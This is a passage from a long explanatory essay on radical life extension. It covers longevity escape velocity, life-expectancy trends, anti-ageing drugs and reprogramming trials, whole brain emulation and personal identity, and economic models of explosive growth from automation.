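Combined with the Gompertz law, this gives a condition on death rates. Let *b* be the rate at which the death rate grows with age, and *r* the rate at which medical progress reduces it at every age. The death rate a person faces changes by a factor of e^(*b* − *r*) each year, so it stops rising if *r* ≥ *b*. If the death rate doubles with every eight years of age, *b* is about 0.087, and medicine would have to cut the death rate at each age by about 8% a year. De Grey puts the required cut at about 10%, because he uses a slightly steeper rise with age.

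If medicine only just meets the condition, everyone's yearly risk of dying stays at its current level. In the earlier example, a 50-year-old would live about 350 more years on average. An 80-year-old would live about 26 more, compared with about 11 without any progress. De Grey concludes that the first person to reach 1,000 is probably only five to ten years younger than the first to reach 150, if death rates keep falling by 10% a year indefinitely.

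He expects a series of therapies to produce that decline. The first might lengthen healthy life by 30%, which would give its earliest patients about 20 more years. During those years, scientists would develop a second generation of treatments that would add another 30%, then a third, and so on.

For this to work, each new therapy must arrive before the benefit of the last one runs out, and it must work in people who have already had the earlier treatments. It must also treat whatever those treatments missed, including conditions that appear only at ages nobody has yet reached. De Grey thinks researchers would spot these conditions in advance and get better at doing so over time. They might, but nobody could study the diseases of 130-year-olds in people until someone reached that age.

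Slow clinical trials are less of a problem for this plan than for a forecast with a specific date. If each generation of treatment adds 20 years of life, researchers could spend ten of them on trials and still have the next generation ready in time. Kurzweil, though, expects escape velocity around 2032, which is too soon to follow even one group of patients for a decade.

De Grey thought effective human therapies were at least 25 years away, and possibly 100. But he thought scientists with perhaps $100 million a year in funding would have a high probability of achieving "robust mouse rejuvenation" within ten years. He meant tripling the time left to mice that had already lived two-thirds of a normal lifespan, so that they would live about 67% longer than normal. In the best-controlled mouse studies, the largest increase in lifespan from any drug treatment so far is 29%.

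### What life expectancy records show

The demographer S. Jay Olshansky has argued since 1990 that such hopes are unrealistic. That year he estimated the limit of life expectancy at around 85, according to UIC's *Despite medical advances, life expectancy gains are slowing*. In 2024 he and three colleagues published "Implausibility of radical life extension in humans in the twenty-first century" in *Nature Aging*.

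"Implausibility of radical life extension in humans in the twenty-first century" examined death rates from 1990 to 2019 in Hong Kong, the United States and the eight countries with the highest life expectancy, including Japan, Switzerland and Australia. It defined radical life extension as a gain of about 0.3 years of life expectancy per calendar year, roughly the pace of the twentieth century. It checked whether any of these populations had sustained that pace, and calculated how far death rates would have to fall for life expectancy to rise further.

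*Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?*, on the longevity news site lifespan.io, reports that gains in life expectancy slowed markedly after 1990. On average, only 5.1% of girls and 1.8% of boys born recently in the places studied are expected to reach 100. Hong Kong has the highest figures, at 12.8% and 4.4%. Deaths also occur within a narrower range of old ages than they used to, which suggests that more people are approaching a limit that has barely changed.

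Each extra year of life expectancy also requires a large fall in death rates. The team calculated that death rates would have to fall by 9.5% to raise men's life expectancy from 82 to 83, and by 20.3% to raise women's from 88 to 89. The Gompertz law with an eight-year doubling gives about 8% for either sex, which is fairly close to the men's figure but too low for women. To raise life expectancy to 110, doctors would have to eliminate most of today's major causes of death.

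Current progress is far short of escape velocity. Sinclair estimates that science now adds about three months of life expectancy per year, while escape velocity requires twelve. His estimate may be too high. It matches the pace of 1990, about 2.5 years per decade, but Smithsonian Magazine's *Human lifespan might be about to hit a ceiling, experts say* reports that the pace had dropped to 1.5 years per decade by the 2010s, and to almost nothing in the United States. If death rates fell by the same percentage at all ages, a gain of 1.5 years per decade would mean a fall of a little over 1% a year, compared with the 8% needed for escape velocity.

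A slowdown in life expectancy at birth can be misleading, however. According to ADA News' *Life expectancy gains may be slowing for current generations*, a *PNAS* study of 23 rich countries forecast that life expectancy for people born between 1939 and 2000 would rise 37% to 52% more slowly than the historical 0.46 years per birth year. The main reason was slower improvement in survival among young children, especially those under five. So few young children now die in rich countries that their survival can hardly improve further, and the resulting slowdown is almost no evidence about whether medicine can change old age.

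In the 1960s, many forecasters also thought that death rates had little further to fall, because medicine had almost eliminated deaths from infectious diseases. Better prevention and treatment of heart disease then brought death rates down again. *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity* gives this history and adds that life expectancy is still rising in the leading regions, such as northern Italy and parts of Spain.

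Olshansky's critics mostly accept his data. De Grey agrees that lifespans will rise by no more than another decade without fundamental breakthroughs against ageing, but he objects that the title calls such breakthroughs implausible when nothing in the paper supports this. Olshansky's team wrote that the limits "are not brick walls" and that treatments aimed at ageing could shift them. The biologist Steven Austad, who bet Olshansky in 2000 that somebody already alive then would reach 150, said the paper changed nothing because both men had always agreed that this would take a breakthrough.

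De Grey is right about the title, because thirty years of death records from people who never had a treatment for ageing can't show what such a treatment would do. The records do show that ordinary medical progress will not bring escape velocity, so anyone who expects it in the 2030s is relying entirely on treatments that are still experimental.

### Where the treatments stand in 2026

The best evidence that drugs can slow ageing comes from the Interventions Testing Program, which the US National Institute on Aging supports. Three laboratories independently test each drug on genetically varied mice of both sexes and publish every result, including failures. Fourteen drugs or combinations have lengthened the mice's lives. Rapamycin, which transplant patients take to prevent rejection, has had the largest effect of any single drug, raising median lifespan by 23% in males and 26% in females.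 Combining it with the diabetes drug acarbose produced a 29% gain in males.

About 80% of these mice die of cancer, so a drug could extend their lives just by preventing tumours. Rapamycin seems to do more than that. When researchers examined treated mice at 22 months, nine of ten kinds of age-related tissue damage were less common, five of them significantly so, in organs including the heart, liver and tendons.

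It's much less clear what these results mean for people. Nine of the fourteen treatments worked only in male mice, and Austad and colleagues don't know why. Severe calorie restriction reliably extends the lives of rodents, but only one of two long studies in rhesus monkeys found that it did the same for them. De Grey predicts that treatments that imitate calorie restriction will add about as many years in people as in shorter-lived animals, which would be a tiny percentage of a human life. PEARL, a placebo-controlled trial of low weekly doses of rapamycin in healthy older adults, lasted 48 weeks, which is long enough to look for side effects and changes in body composition but far too short to find out whether people live longer.

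Senolytics are drugs that kill senescent cells. In 2018 researchers at the Mayo Clinic reported that old mice given a combination of senolytics intermittently lived 36% longer from the start of treatment than untreated mice. Results in people have been disappointing so far. In 2020 Unity Biotechnology's senolytic did no better than a placebo against painful knee arthritis.

Partial cellular reprogramming is the most ambitious approach. In 2006 the Japanese scientist Shinya Yamanaka showed that four genes can turn an adult cell back into something like an embryonic stem cell. Doing this throughout a living body would be disastrous, because cells would lose their specialised identities and some would form tumours. Sinclair's laboratory therefore dropped the gene most closely linked to cancer and switched on the other three for a limited time, hoping to make old cells younger without changing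 their type. In 2020 his team reported that this regenerated nerve cells in mice with damaged optic nerves and reversed vision loss in old mice and in mice with glaucoma (Ledford, 2026, *World-first*).

Life Biosciences, which Sinclair co-founded, is now running the first human trial of the method. Its treatment, ER-100, uses a harmless virus to carry the three genes into the eye, where they stay off until the patient takes the antibiotic doxycycline. If something goes wrong, doctors can switch the genes off by stopping the antibiotic. The eye is a fairly safe place to start, because side effects there are less likely to kill the patient than in some other organs.

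The company plans to treat up to 18 people, 12 with glaucoma and six with NAION, a sudden form of optic nerve damage. 凤凰网's *返老还童”疗法首次用于人体！2名青光眼患者视野出现改善* (2026) describes the first results. Three glaucoma patients received the lowest dose in one eye and then took doxycycline daily under an eight-week plan. By day 56, none had suffered a serious side effect, and two showed signs of improvement on visual field tests. The trial's safety board has since approved a higher dose.

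Park (2026), in *Eye Cells May Have Been Rejuvenated for the First Time in People*, says the treatment appears safe, which is the main thing this phase is meant to test. The improvement in vision is very weak evidence that it works. There was no placebo group, and if each patient had an even chance of scoring better by luck, at least two out of three would improve half the time. It also isn't known whether the gains will last now that the antibiotic has stopped. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Evaluating ER-100 for Safety in People With Glaucoma* lists a follow-up period of up to five years, which matters because a cancer could take years to appear.

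Even a complete success would treat only one kind of nerve cell. The company's chief scientific officer, Sharon Rosenzweig-Lipson, told Ledford that it is taking "one age-related disease at a time" and is not yet attempting whole-body rejuvenation.

Sinclair is attempting that separately with SL-100, a mixture of small molecules that patients would swallow. In October 2026 his laboratory reported that SL-100 lengthened average lifespan by 25% in mice bred to age very fast. Griffin notes that the gain in median lifespan, 15.4%, was not statistically significant, and that the laboratory has published neither the data nor the ingredients. Another Harvard group tried a chemical cocktail on live mice and found that it either did nothing or poisoned them, depending on the dose.

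AI has already improved the reprogramming proteins. In August 2025 OpenAI and Retro Biosciences, a longevity company in which Altman has invested heavily, announced that a specialised language model had redesigned two of Yamanaka's proteins. In laboratory dishes, the new versions raised stem-cell markers more than 50 times as much as the natural ones did. They could make it easier to grow replacement cells outside the body. They are less obviously useful for rejuvenating cells inside the body, where the main danger is pushing cells too far towards the stem-cell state.

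### Why ageing is so slow to test

Researchers have no accepted way to measure how fast a person is ageing, so the surest test of an anti-ageing drug is whether people who take it live longer, which could take years to find out. Under the Gompertz law, a drug that slowed ageing by a fifth would make the risk of death double every ten years instead of every eight. People taking it would have a death rate only about 8% lower than people who weren't after five years, and about 16% lower after ten. A trial would need a very large number of volunteers to detect such small differences. If a treatment reversed ageing, death rates would fall soon after people took it, so a trial could detect the effect sooner.

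A reliable biomarker (a measurable sign of how fast the body is ageing) could make these trials much shorter by serving as a surrogate endpoint. The best-known candidates are "ageing clocks", which estimate a person's biological age from chemical marks on DNA or from proteins in the blood. Insilico's trial of rentosertib, the AI-designed drug for scarred lungs, was an early test of these clocks. *Rentosertib puts aging clocks to the clinical test* (Garth, 2026) reports that six protein-based clocks detected signs of younger biological age. But the patients were ill, and a drug that made their lungs healthier could have changed the same proteins without slowing ageing anywhere else. A trial in healthy people would avoid this problem, though the clocks would still need the same slow validation as any other surrogate.

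Austad and colleagues are looking for changes that all slow-ageing mice share, whether a drug, a diet or a mutation slowed their ageing. They have proposed twelve candidates, and AI could search for more. Because mice live only about three years, researchers can soon compare each candidate with actual lifespans. The team wants to study dogs, monkeys and people next. Dogs would be especially useful because they share people's homes and many of their diseases, and most live less than 15 years.

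## Whether a mind could be copied or replaced and the person survive

A second possible route to very long life is whole brain emulation, or uploading, which means running a computer model of a particular brain that is detailed enough to think and act as that brain would. An emulation wouldn't age, people could store spare copies of it, and it might run faster than a living brain.

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) is the roadmap that most later work starts from. Its plan requires little understanding of how minds work. If engineers know what all the parts of a brain are and how each part responds to its neighbours, they can run the model and let the thinking emerge. The plan assumes what the roadmap calls scale separation, meaning that at some level between atoms and whole brain regions, finer detail stops mattering. Similarly, someone emulating an old computer can copy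 what its bits do and ignore the electrons. If brains have no such level, emulation is infeasible. The experts at the workshop behind the roadmap mostly put the right level somewhere between the firing of individual neurons and the concentrations of chemicals inside them.

### From a brain to a program

The first step, scanning, destroys the brain. Technicians fix the tissue chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. The workshop's experts wanted to see details 5 nanometres across. Sandberg and Bostrom thought MRI was the only harmless method that might work even in principle, but the drift of water molecules in living tissue limits its resolution to about 7,700 nanometres. They also considered swarms of tiny machines inside the brain, an idea Kurzweil favours, but the fibres needed to carry the data out would take up about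 41% of the space that blood normally fills.

Software then follows each neuron from slice to slice and marks its synapses, the junctions where it signals to other neurons. People correct the mistakes, and the result is a wiring diagram called a connectome.

The next step is to work out how each cell behaves. A connectome shows which neurons connect and through how many synapses. It doesn't show how strong each synapse is, how long its signals take or what electrical properties each neuron has, as the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026). Researchers can estimate some of this by recording from living neurons. They can also swell the preserved tissue until a light microscope can pick out synapses and labelled proteins.

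Then someone has to run the model. In the simplest kind, a neuron's voltage drifts back to a resting level while incoming signals push it up or down, and the neuron fires when the voltage crosses a threshold. Philip Shiu and colleagues modelled a whole fly brain this way in 2024. They gave every neuron the same properties and used one formula for every connection:

strength = *W* × *s* × *n*

Here *n* is the number of synapses, *s* is +1 if the sending neuron excites others and −1 if it inhibits them, and *W* is a single constant for the whole brain. The team chose *W* so that stimulating the fly's sugar sensors 100 times a second drove a neuron that extends the mouthparts to about 80% of its maximum firing rate.

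Finally, researchers have to test whether the model behaves like the original and does so for the same reasons. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. It might imitate the writer very well, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably make one up. An emulation would have the memory, or report that it didn't.

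### From 300 neurons to 86 billion

Zanichelli and colleagues reviewed the progress in each of the most studied animals:

| Brain | Neurons | Wiring map | What models have reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 300 | Complete | Zigzag crawling, simple sensing |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 | Complete | Feeding and grooming circuits, motion vision |
| Mouse | About 70 million | 1 mm³, or 0.2% | Activity in parts of the visual cortex |
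| Human | About 86 billion | 1 mm³, or under 0.0001% | Activity behind a reflex eye movement, using statistical wiring |

The fly is the largest adult animal with a complete map of its brain's wiring. FlyWire, a project based at Princeton, published the map of a female's brain in October 2024, with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Proofreading it took 33 person-years. When Shiu's team checked their model against experiments on real flies, 91% of 164 predictions were right. That is impressive for a model with one fitted constant, and it suggests that wiring explains much of how a fly's brain works. But the tests concentrated on two well-understood circuits, and the model's neurons stay silent until something stimulates them, unlike those of a living fly.

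In September 2026 researchers published a map of the wiring of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, about 166,000 neurons. MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026) says the map allows the first comparison of male and female fly brains at the level of synapses. Because the map includes the nerve cord, which carries commands to the muscles, modellers can now try to connect a simulated brain to a simulated body through the fly's own wiring.

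In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems had already shown a virtual fly driven by a model with over 125,000 neurons, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. The company announced that it had "uploaded" a fly, although Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) calls the result "still very much a work-in-progress". Two weeks later, The Transmitter reported that Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington had trained a network based on a worm's connectome to drive a virtual fly's body. A worm has no legs, so its wiring can't contain a program for six-legged walking. Lifelike movement in a trained model is therefore poor evidence that the wiring produced it. Mineault, who concludes that "we have not uploaded flies", found the same problem in the fly demonstrations that spread online after September's map came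 out. One virtual fly played the video game Beat Saber, but its maker had overtrained it on a single track and it hardly used its vision.

Research on the worm gives the best reason to expect the third step to be hard. Biologists have had a map of its wiring since 1986 but still have no faithful emulation of it. One team stimulated neurons in the worm's head and measured the effects on others, across 23,433 pairs. Signals often didn't flow as expected from the wiring, because neurons also communicate through chemicals released outside synapses. However, the tools for such experiments are recent, and Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation.

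The largest mouse map, published in 2025 by a consortium called MICrONS, covers a cubic millimetre of visual cortex containing about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. The consortium also recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons while the mouse was alive, so researchers can compare it with the wiring. Another team trained a neural network on recordings from mouse visual cortex, and it predicted how the neurons would respond to new films. Because the network learned from the neurons' activity and not their wiring, it is more like the diary model than an emulation.

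The human brain has over 600,000 times as many neurons as the fly's. In the largest human sample mapped, about a cubic millimetre, software found about 16,000 cells, of which people had fully proofread 104 when the map was published. Supercomputers have already run networks of 86 billion simplified neurons, about the number in a human brain, so the number of neurons is no longer the obstacle. But nobody has a map of any particular person's wiring to put into such a network.

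### What superintelligence could speed up

The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the worm to roughly $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 each, mapping a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that a mouse connectome would cost $200–300 million for imaging and $7–21 billion for human proofreading. AI has probably made the proofreading estimate obsolete, since Zanichelli and colleagues say the newest tracing software cuts the cost of proofreading to about that of imaging.

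The amount of imaging work is harder to reduce. The Wellcome estimate is that 20 electron microscopes would need about five years to image a mouse brain. A human brain is about 3,000 times larger, so at that rate imaging one would take 30,000 microscopes ten years. An economy as rich as Musk predicts could presumably build them.

Recording from living brains is hard even with ample funding, because tissue scatters light. Researchers can record about a million of a mouse's neurons at once, little more than 1% of the total, and no easily foreseeable technology would capture them all. So they will have to learn to predict a neuron's behaviour from its shape and chemistry, using small animals in which they can measure everything. AI might be very good at finding that relationship, if it exists and the experiments supply enough data. According to the Allen Institute, a human emulation is "likely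 a few decades away". Superintelligence could plausibly shorten that, but anyone who dies before emulation is possible would need their brain preserved well enough to scan later.

### Would it be the same person?

Suppose a hospital scans a woman called Ana without harming her, and starts an emulation that remembers her childhood and is sure it is Ana. Ana is still lying in the scanner. The staff offer to kill her painlessly, saying she will live on in the computer. Most people in her position would refuse. But a destructive scan has the same result, except that she dies before the emulation starts.

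The roboticist Hans Moravec described a different procedure in 1988, in which surgeons replace Ana's neurons one at a time with artificial ones that send and receive the same signals. She stays awake, and there is never more than one Ana. Sandberg and Bostrom doubt that the first emulation will come about this way, because the devices would have to connect to living tissue at a microscopic scale while the tissue keeps working. Even to finish in ten years, surgeons would have to replace about 270 neurons every second.

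Many philosophers think that a person survives as long as their psychology is continuous, meaning that an overlapping chain of memories, intentions and character traits connects them over time. On this view Ana survives the replacement. The copy is a problem for this view because the woman in the scanner and the emulation are both continuous with yesterday's Ana. If both are yesterday's Ana, they must be the same person. But they aren't, since one can be in pain while the other is not.

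The usual fix is to add that a person survives only if there is no competitor. Then the emulation is Ana if the scan kills her, but not if she lives. Bernard Williams objected to this kind of rule in the 1950s, arguing that whether someone is the same person shouldn't depend on what happens to somebody else. Robert Nozick accepted that it can, and held that a person survives as their closest continuer. On David Lewis's view, two people shared Ana's body all along and separated only at the scan. Both replies are consistent, but neither would reassure Ana much if she were about to be scanned.

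Others hold that people are living bodies. Eric Olson argues that each of us is a human animal, which cannot move into a computer. On this view, a copy is a new being with false memories of having had a body. Replacement is less clear. Bodies exchange their matter all the time and people survive artificial hips, but an animal whose whole brain is artificial may no longer be the same animal, or an animal at all. The main objection is that if surgeons moved Ana's cerebrum into another body, most people would say that she had gone with it. Olson replies that this intuition may reflect what we care about in a person rather than which animal she is.

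Derek Parfit went further in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), arguing that what matters in survival is psychological continuity, with or without identity. He imagined a man whose brain hemispheres are transplanted into different bodies, producing two people with his memories and character. If only one transplant had worked, the man would have survived. He can't be identical to both people, but it would be strange to treat two successes as equivalent to death. If Parfit is right, and the emulation is conscious, a destructive scan is about as good as ordinary survival.

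Parfit knew that this is hard to believe. He thought people resist it because they imagine that a person is something beyond a brain, a body and a series of experiences. Mark Johnston has replied that one bizarre case proves too little, since we might reasonably extend our concern to both of the people who result from a division and still care about identity everywhere else. His logic seems right to me, but it leaves open how to treat an emulation. No experiment can help, because the emulation will insist that it is Ana whichever view is true.

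### Schneider's argument against merging

The philosopher Susan Schneider applied these puzzles to merging with AI in *Artificial You* (2019). She observes that enthusiasts such as Kurzweil tend to think of a person as a pattern of information, which can move to new hardware. She objects partly because of the problem of copies, since a pattern, unlike a person, can exist in many places at once. She also points out that people who merge with AI want to change the pattern. Someone who adds new senses, multiplies her memory and replaces her ways of reasoning may keep so little of the old pattern that, by the enthusiasts' own standard, she has died and a cleverer being has taken her place. Schneider thinks the enthusiasts need to explain how much change is too much, and she doesn't think they have.

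She also worries about consciousness. Nobody knows whether chips can support it, so replacing the parts of the brain responsible for it might leave no one conscious. She doesn't claim to know that merging would be fatal, but she advises humility about the metaphysics before risking one's life on it.

One reply is that ordinary life also changes the pattern greatly. A woman of fifty shares few memories or opinions with her five-year-old self, but we still say that she survived, because she changed little from one year to the next. Slow enhancement might work the same way. But Sandberg and Bostrom mention Parfit's thought experiment in which tiny steps turn one person into somebody else entirely. The original person may be lost at some point that we can't identify, or there may be no such point.

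David Chalmers has the best-known reply on consciousness. If it disappeared during neuron-by-neuron replacement, he argues, it would either vanish abruptly when surgeons replaced one particular neuron or fade while Ana sincerely reported that everything looked as vivid as ever. He finds both implausible and concludes that her experience would probably remain. John Searle thought consciousness could disappear while behaviour stayed the same. Chalmers' argument seems stronger to me, but it requires the artificial neurons to do exactly what the old ones did. An enhancement is supposed to do something different, so the argument supports the case for replacement more than the case for merging.

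Schneider's argument is also weaker if the machine doesn't replace any part of the brain. A person who stops using an implant that only reads signals, for example, still has her own mind. The difficulty grows as a person depends more on the machine. Sandberg and Bostrom consider someone who keeps so much of herself in external software that her brain is no longer essential. They call this a transition to a posthuman state rather than an emulation.

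Nicholas Agar treats the uncertainty as a wager. A healthy person who uploads destructively would lose her life if Searle is right, and would only improve an already good life if he is wrong. The same reasoning favours uploading for someone with a week to live, since she has very little to lose.

### What backups could not prevent

If a person can survive as a copy, backups would protect her from accidents that kill her body. She would lose only what had happened since the last backup. Backups would not make her immortal, because some disasters would destroy every copy at once.

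Suppose she keeps *n* copies, each with a yearly chance *q* of destruction, and replaces any that she loses. Suppose also that a common disaster, such as a war or a flaw in the software they all use, has a yearly chance *c* of destroying all of them. Her risk of dying in a given year is then about

*c* + *q*^*n*

With *q* at 1 in 100, three copies reduce the second term to one in a million. But if *c* is 1 in 10,000, she can expect about 10,000 years no matter how many more copies she makes. To live longer, she has to keep the copies in less similar conditions, for example in distant places, on different systems and under different owners.

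A copy is also useless without a machine to run it, electricity, software that can still read the file, and somebody willing to pay. A raw scan of a human brain at 10 nanometres would fill 2 to 2.8 billion terabytes. The finished emulation might be far smaller, about 1,300 to 2,600 terabytes if each neuron needs as much memory as Zanichelli and colleagues estimate for a mouse. A prosperous society could store many people at that size, but a society that collapsed might be unable to run any of them even if it kept the disks.

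Any constant risk of death makes death certain in the end. To have a real chance of never dying, she would need the risk to keep shrinking. If her risk of a fatal accident started at 1 in 10,000 a year and halved every century, she would have about a 98% chance of never having one.

She probably still couldn't live for ever, because of physics. The last stars will burn out in roughly 100 trillion years, and after that any computer must run on stored energy. In 1979 the physicist Freeman Dyson proposed that a mind could make a finite store last for ever by thinking more and more slowly as the universe cooled. But in 1998 astronomers discovered that the expansion of the universe is accelerating. If that continues, the universe never cools below a tiny but fixed temperature *T*, and erasing one bit of information takes at least *kT* ln 2 of energy, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant. Lawrence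 Krauss and Glenn Starkman concluded that a finite store of energy then allows only a finite number of thoughts.

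## How automation could multiply output, and what could slow it

Musk's formula for abundance, the average productivity of a robot times the number of robots, leaves out human workers. In today's economy, they limit how fast output can grow. A company can buy more machines, but it needs people to run them, and it can't manufacture people. If machines could do all the work, factories could expand the workforce by building more machines.

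Economists study this with a production function, a formula for how much an economy makes from what it has. A common one is

*Y* = *A* × *L*^0.7 × *K*^0.3

Here *Y* is output, *L* is labour, and *K* is capital (machines, buildings and computers). *A* is productivity, which rises as people find better ways to do things. Doubling both labour and capital doubles output, but doubling capital alone raises it by only 23%, because each extra machine adds less when the number of workers stays the same. Output per person therefore keeps rising only if new ideas keep raising *A*.

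If AI and robots could do everything a worker does, businesses could buy more labour just as they buy more machines, and a shortage of people would no longer limit growth. An economy that doubled both its machines and its artificial workers would double its output, which would let it invest twice as much in the next round.

Growth of this kind isn't necessarily fast. If $100 of robots, computers and factories produced $40 of output a year, and their owners reinvested a fifth of that, they would add $8 of equipment a year. If $5 of the old equipment wore out each year, the economy would grow by 3% a year, about as fast as the world economy does now. Faster growth requires cheaper artificial workers, more reinvestment or better ideas.

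Automated research could supply the ideas. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, use an estimate implying that doubling research effort eventually raises US productivity by about 25%. An economy that doubled its machines, its artificial workers and its research would then produce 2.5 times as much, and the next doubling would come sooner. Growth would still accelerate if land or energy became scarce, as long as doubling all the machines and workers raised output by at least 60%. Growth seems to have accelerated in a similar way before about 1900, when more output fed more people, who had more ideas. The acceleration stopped when families in richer countries began having fewer children.

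Automating production probably matters more than automating research. Trammell and Korinek find that full automation of production would greatly raise growth on its own, while automating research alone might not.

### The case for explosive growth

Erdil and Besiroglu call growth explosive when world output rises within a year to at least 30% above its previous peak. At 30% a year, output doubles in about 2.6 years and grows nearly 14-fold in a decade. At 3% a year, doubling takes about 23 years.

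Their most concrete argument concerns the price of an artificial worker. Using US figures for labour and capital, they calculate that growth exceeds 30% a year if the computing needed to replace one worker costs less than

$150,000 × *s*^(10/7)

where *s* is the share of output that people invest. If they invest a fifth, the limit is about $15,000. That was also roughly the cost in 2023, if a computer needs 10^15 operations a second to match a human brain. If it needs ten times as many, the argument fails at 2023 prices, though the price of computing was halving about every two and a half years. The calculation leaves out the cost of robot bodies.

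Erdil and Besiroglu also examine nine objections and judge most of them unlikely to prevent explosive growth. On regulation, they note that England once banned skilled workers from emigrating and manufacturers from exporting machinery, but smugglers got both out, and Parliament had dropped the bans by the 1840s. They give about even odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century, but warn against confidence because they are applying growth models far outside the conditions in which economists have tested them.

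*GATE* (2025) is a fuller model from Epoch AI, the research group where Erdil and Besiroglu worked. In the model, investment pays for chips and better algorithms, which let AI do more tasks. That raises output, and part of the extra output funds more investment. While AI is taking over tasks, the simulated world economy grows at 2 to 20 times the historical rate of 3% a year.

Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, expected explosive growth in the GATE model but were surprised by how early it began. Growth could exceed 20% a year once AI could do 30% of economically useful tasks, and 30% a year once it could do about 50–70%. They then tried more pessimistic assumptions, in which developers captured little of the benefit of their own research, investors doubted that full automation was possible, and displaced workers never moved to other tasks. Growth still reached 12%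 a year when AI could do 40% of tasks, about the peak rate in East Asia's twentieth-century booms.

Some of GATE's results are plainly unrealistic. Its default settings produce $25 trillion of AI investment in 2025, fifty times the sum OpenAI announced for its Stargate data centres, and growth of 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. One reason is that the model assumes software can replace any worker without needing a robot. The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), also lists omissions that lower the model's growth estimates, chiefly technological progress outside AI.

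### Robots building robots

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, calculates how fast the US economy could double if robots and computers replaced every worker and all output went into expanding it. He uses the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, such as the electricity and ore used to make aluminium, and companion tables of the equipment each industry holds. He finds that with production methods from 2017 and no new inventions, the economy could double about once a year.

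The price of robots hardly affects this result. A $30,000 robot that did $30-an-hour work around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks. The main delay is the time factories and heavy machinery take to produce their own equivalent in new factories and machinery. Construction delays lengthen the doubling time, but it stays well under two years. If people consumed half of the output instead of reinvesting it all, the economy would double every 20 months. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*, a later instalment of his technical series, cuts the central estimate to between four and eight months by allowing production methods to adapt to cheap labour.

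These rates describe an economy that already consists mostly of heavy industry. Binder thinks that if AI able to do all human work arrived today, total production would take several years to double, and electricity generation about four years. *The Industrial Explosion* also estimates that robot factories would double roughly once a year. It expects an earlier stage in which AI directs human workers and raises physical output about tenfold. That figure is the product of three rough guesses: workers become twice as productive, organisations run three times as well, and twice as many people do manual work. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double, according to another copy of *The Industrial Explosion*.

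A table of broad industries can hide a bottleneck inside one of them. In the comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, a reader suggested that it might be very hard to double production of the most advanced chips every year, however much money went into it. Binder replied that chips make up only a small part of the capital the economy would need, but acknowledged that he hadn't studied them in detail. Even so, a chip shortage could still limit growth, because robots don't work without chips and extra steel can't replace them.

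Another reader asked who would buy a car every other day. A partial answer in Binder's essay is that countries and companies would keep reinvesting to keep up with their rivals. That could well keep the factories busy, but an arms race is far from the abundance that Musk and Altman describe.

### Weak links and Baumol's cost disease

In the 1960s the economist William Baumol pointed out that a string quartet needs as many players, for as many minutes, as it did in Beethoven's day, while factory workers produce many times more than they used to. Musicians' pay has to keep up with factory pay to attract people to the profession, so concerts become more expensive relative to manufactured goods. Because of this effect, known as Baumol's cost disease, activities that improve slowly take up a growing share of spending, and economic growth slows towards their rate of improvement.

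Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied the idea to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). In their model, machines can take over nearly every task while growth stays modest, because output still depends on the few tasks that are hard to improve. They also found that growth could explode if AI fully automated both production and research. Later work calls a task a weak link if output depends on it and it stays slow or costly when other tasks are automated.

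Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes Charles Jones's observation that an ordinary desk now holds about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s. Yet the US economy kept growing at about 2% a year. Jones explains in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. AI can increasingly make such decisions, so the comparison with computing may understate AI's effect.

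Daron Acemoglu reached his much-quoted low estimate differently. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he assumed that AI could affect about a fifth of work tasks, that companies would find it worth using on roughly a quarter of those within ten years, and that it would cut costs there by about 15%. Multiplying these figures gives a productivity gain of about 0.7% over the whole decade. Binder objects that this amounts to assuming AI's abilities stay at their 2023 level, and he is right that the estimate is of little use for predicting the effects of AI that can do most jobs. Even for the coming decade, the result depends heavily on the inputs. Aghion and Simon Bunel revised some of them and got about 0.7 percentage points of extra growth every year.

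Forecasts of the extra growth from AI differ by a factor of about a hundred. *Forecasts of AI Growth Extended* (Cunningham, 2025) lists 0.29% from European Central Bank researchers, 0.25–0.6% from the OECD and 30% from Epoch AI.

### If machines took over half of all work

Suppose 50 people put up house frames and 50 fit out the interiors, and then machines take over the framing at no cost. The number of houses finished stays the same if the framers stop working, and doubles if they all retrain as fitters, because 100 people then do the fitting instead of 50. The bottleneck rule applies to workers as it does to time, so **automating half of all work can at most double output when tasks must be done in fixed proportions**.

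Real economies have some flexibility. If frames cost nothing, builders might choose designs with more framing and less fitting out. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is roughly how far the mix of two inputs shifts, in per cent, when their relative price changes by 1%. It is zero when proportions are fixed. If a share *f* of tasks still needs people, the rest cost nothing and displaced workers move to the remaining tasks, output rises by a factor of

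(1/*f*)^(1/(1 − σ))

If the displaced workers stay idle, the exponent is σ/(1 − σ) instead. With half of all work automated (*f* = 0.5), the gains are:

| Elasticity of substitution | Displaced workers move | Displaced workers stay idle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 2 times | No gain |
| 0.3 | 2.7 times | 1.3 times |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 2 times |
| 0.61 | 5.8 times | 2.9 times |
| 1 | No limit | No limit |

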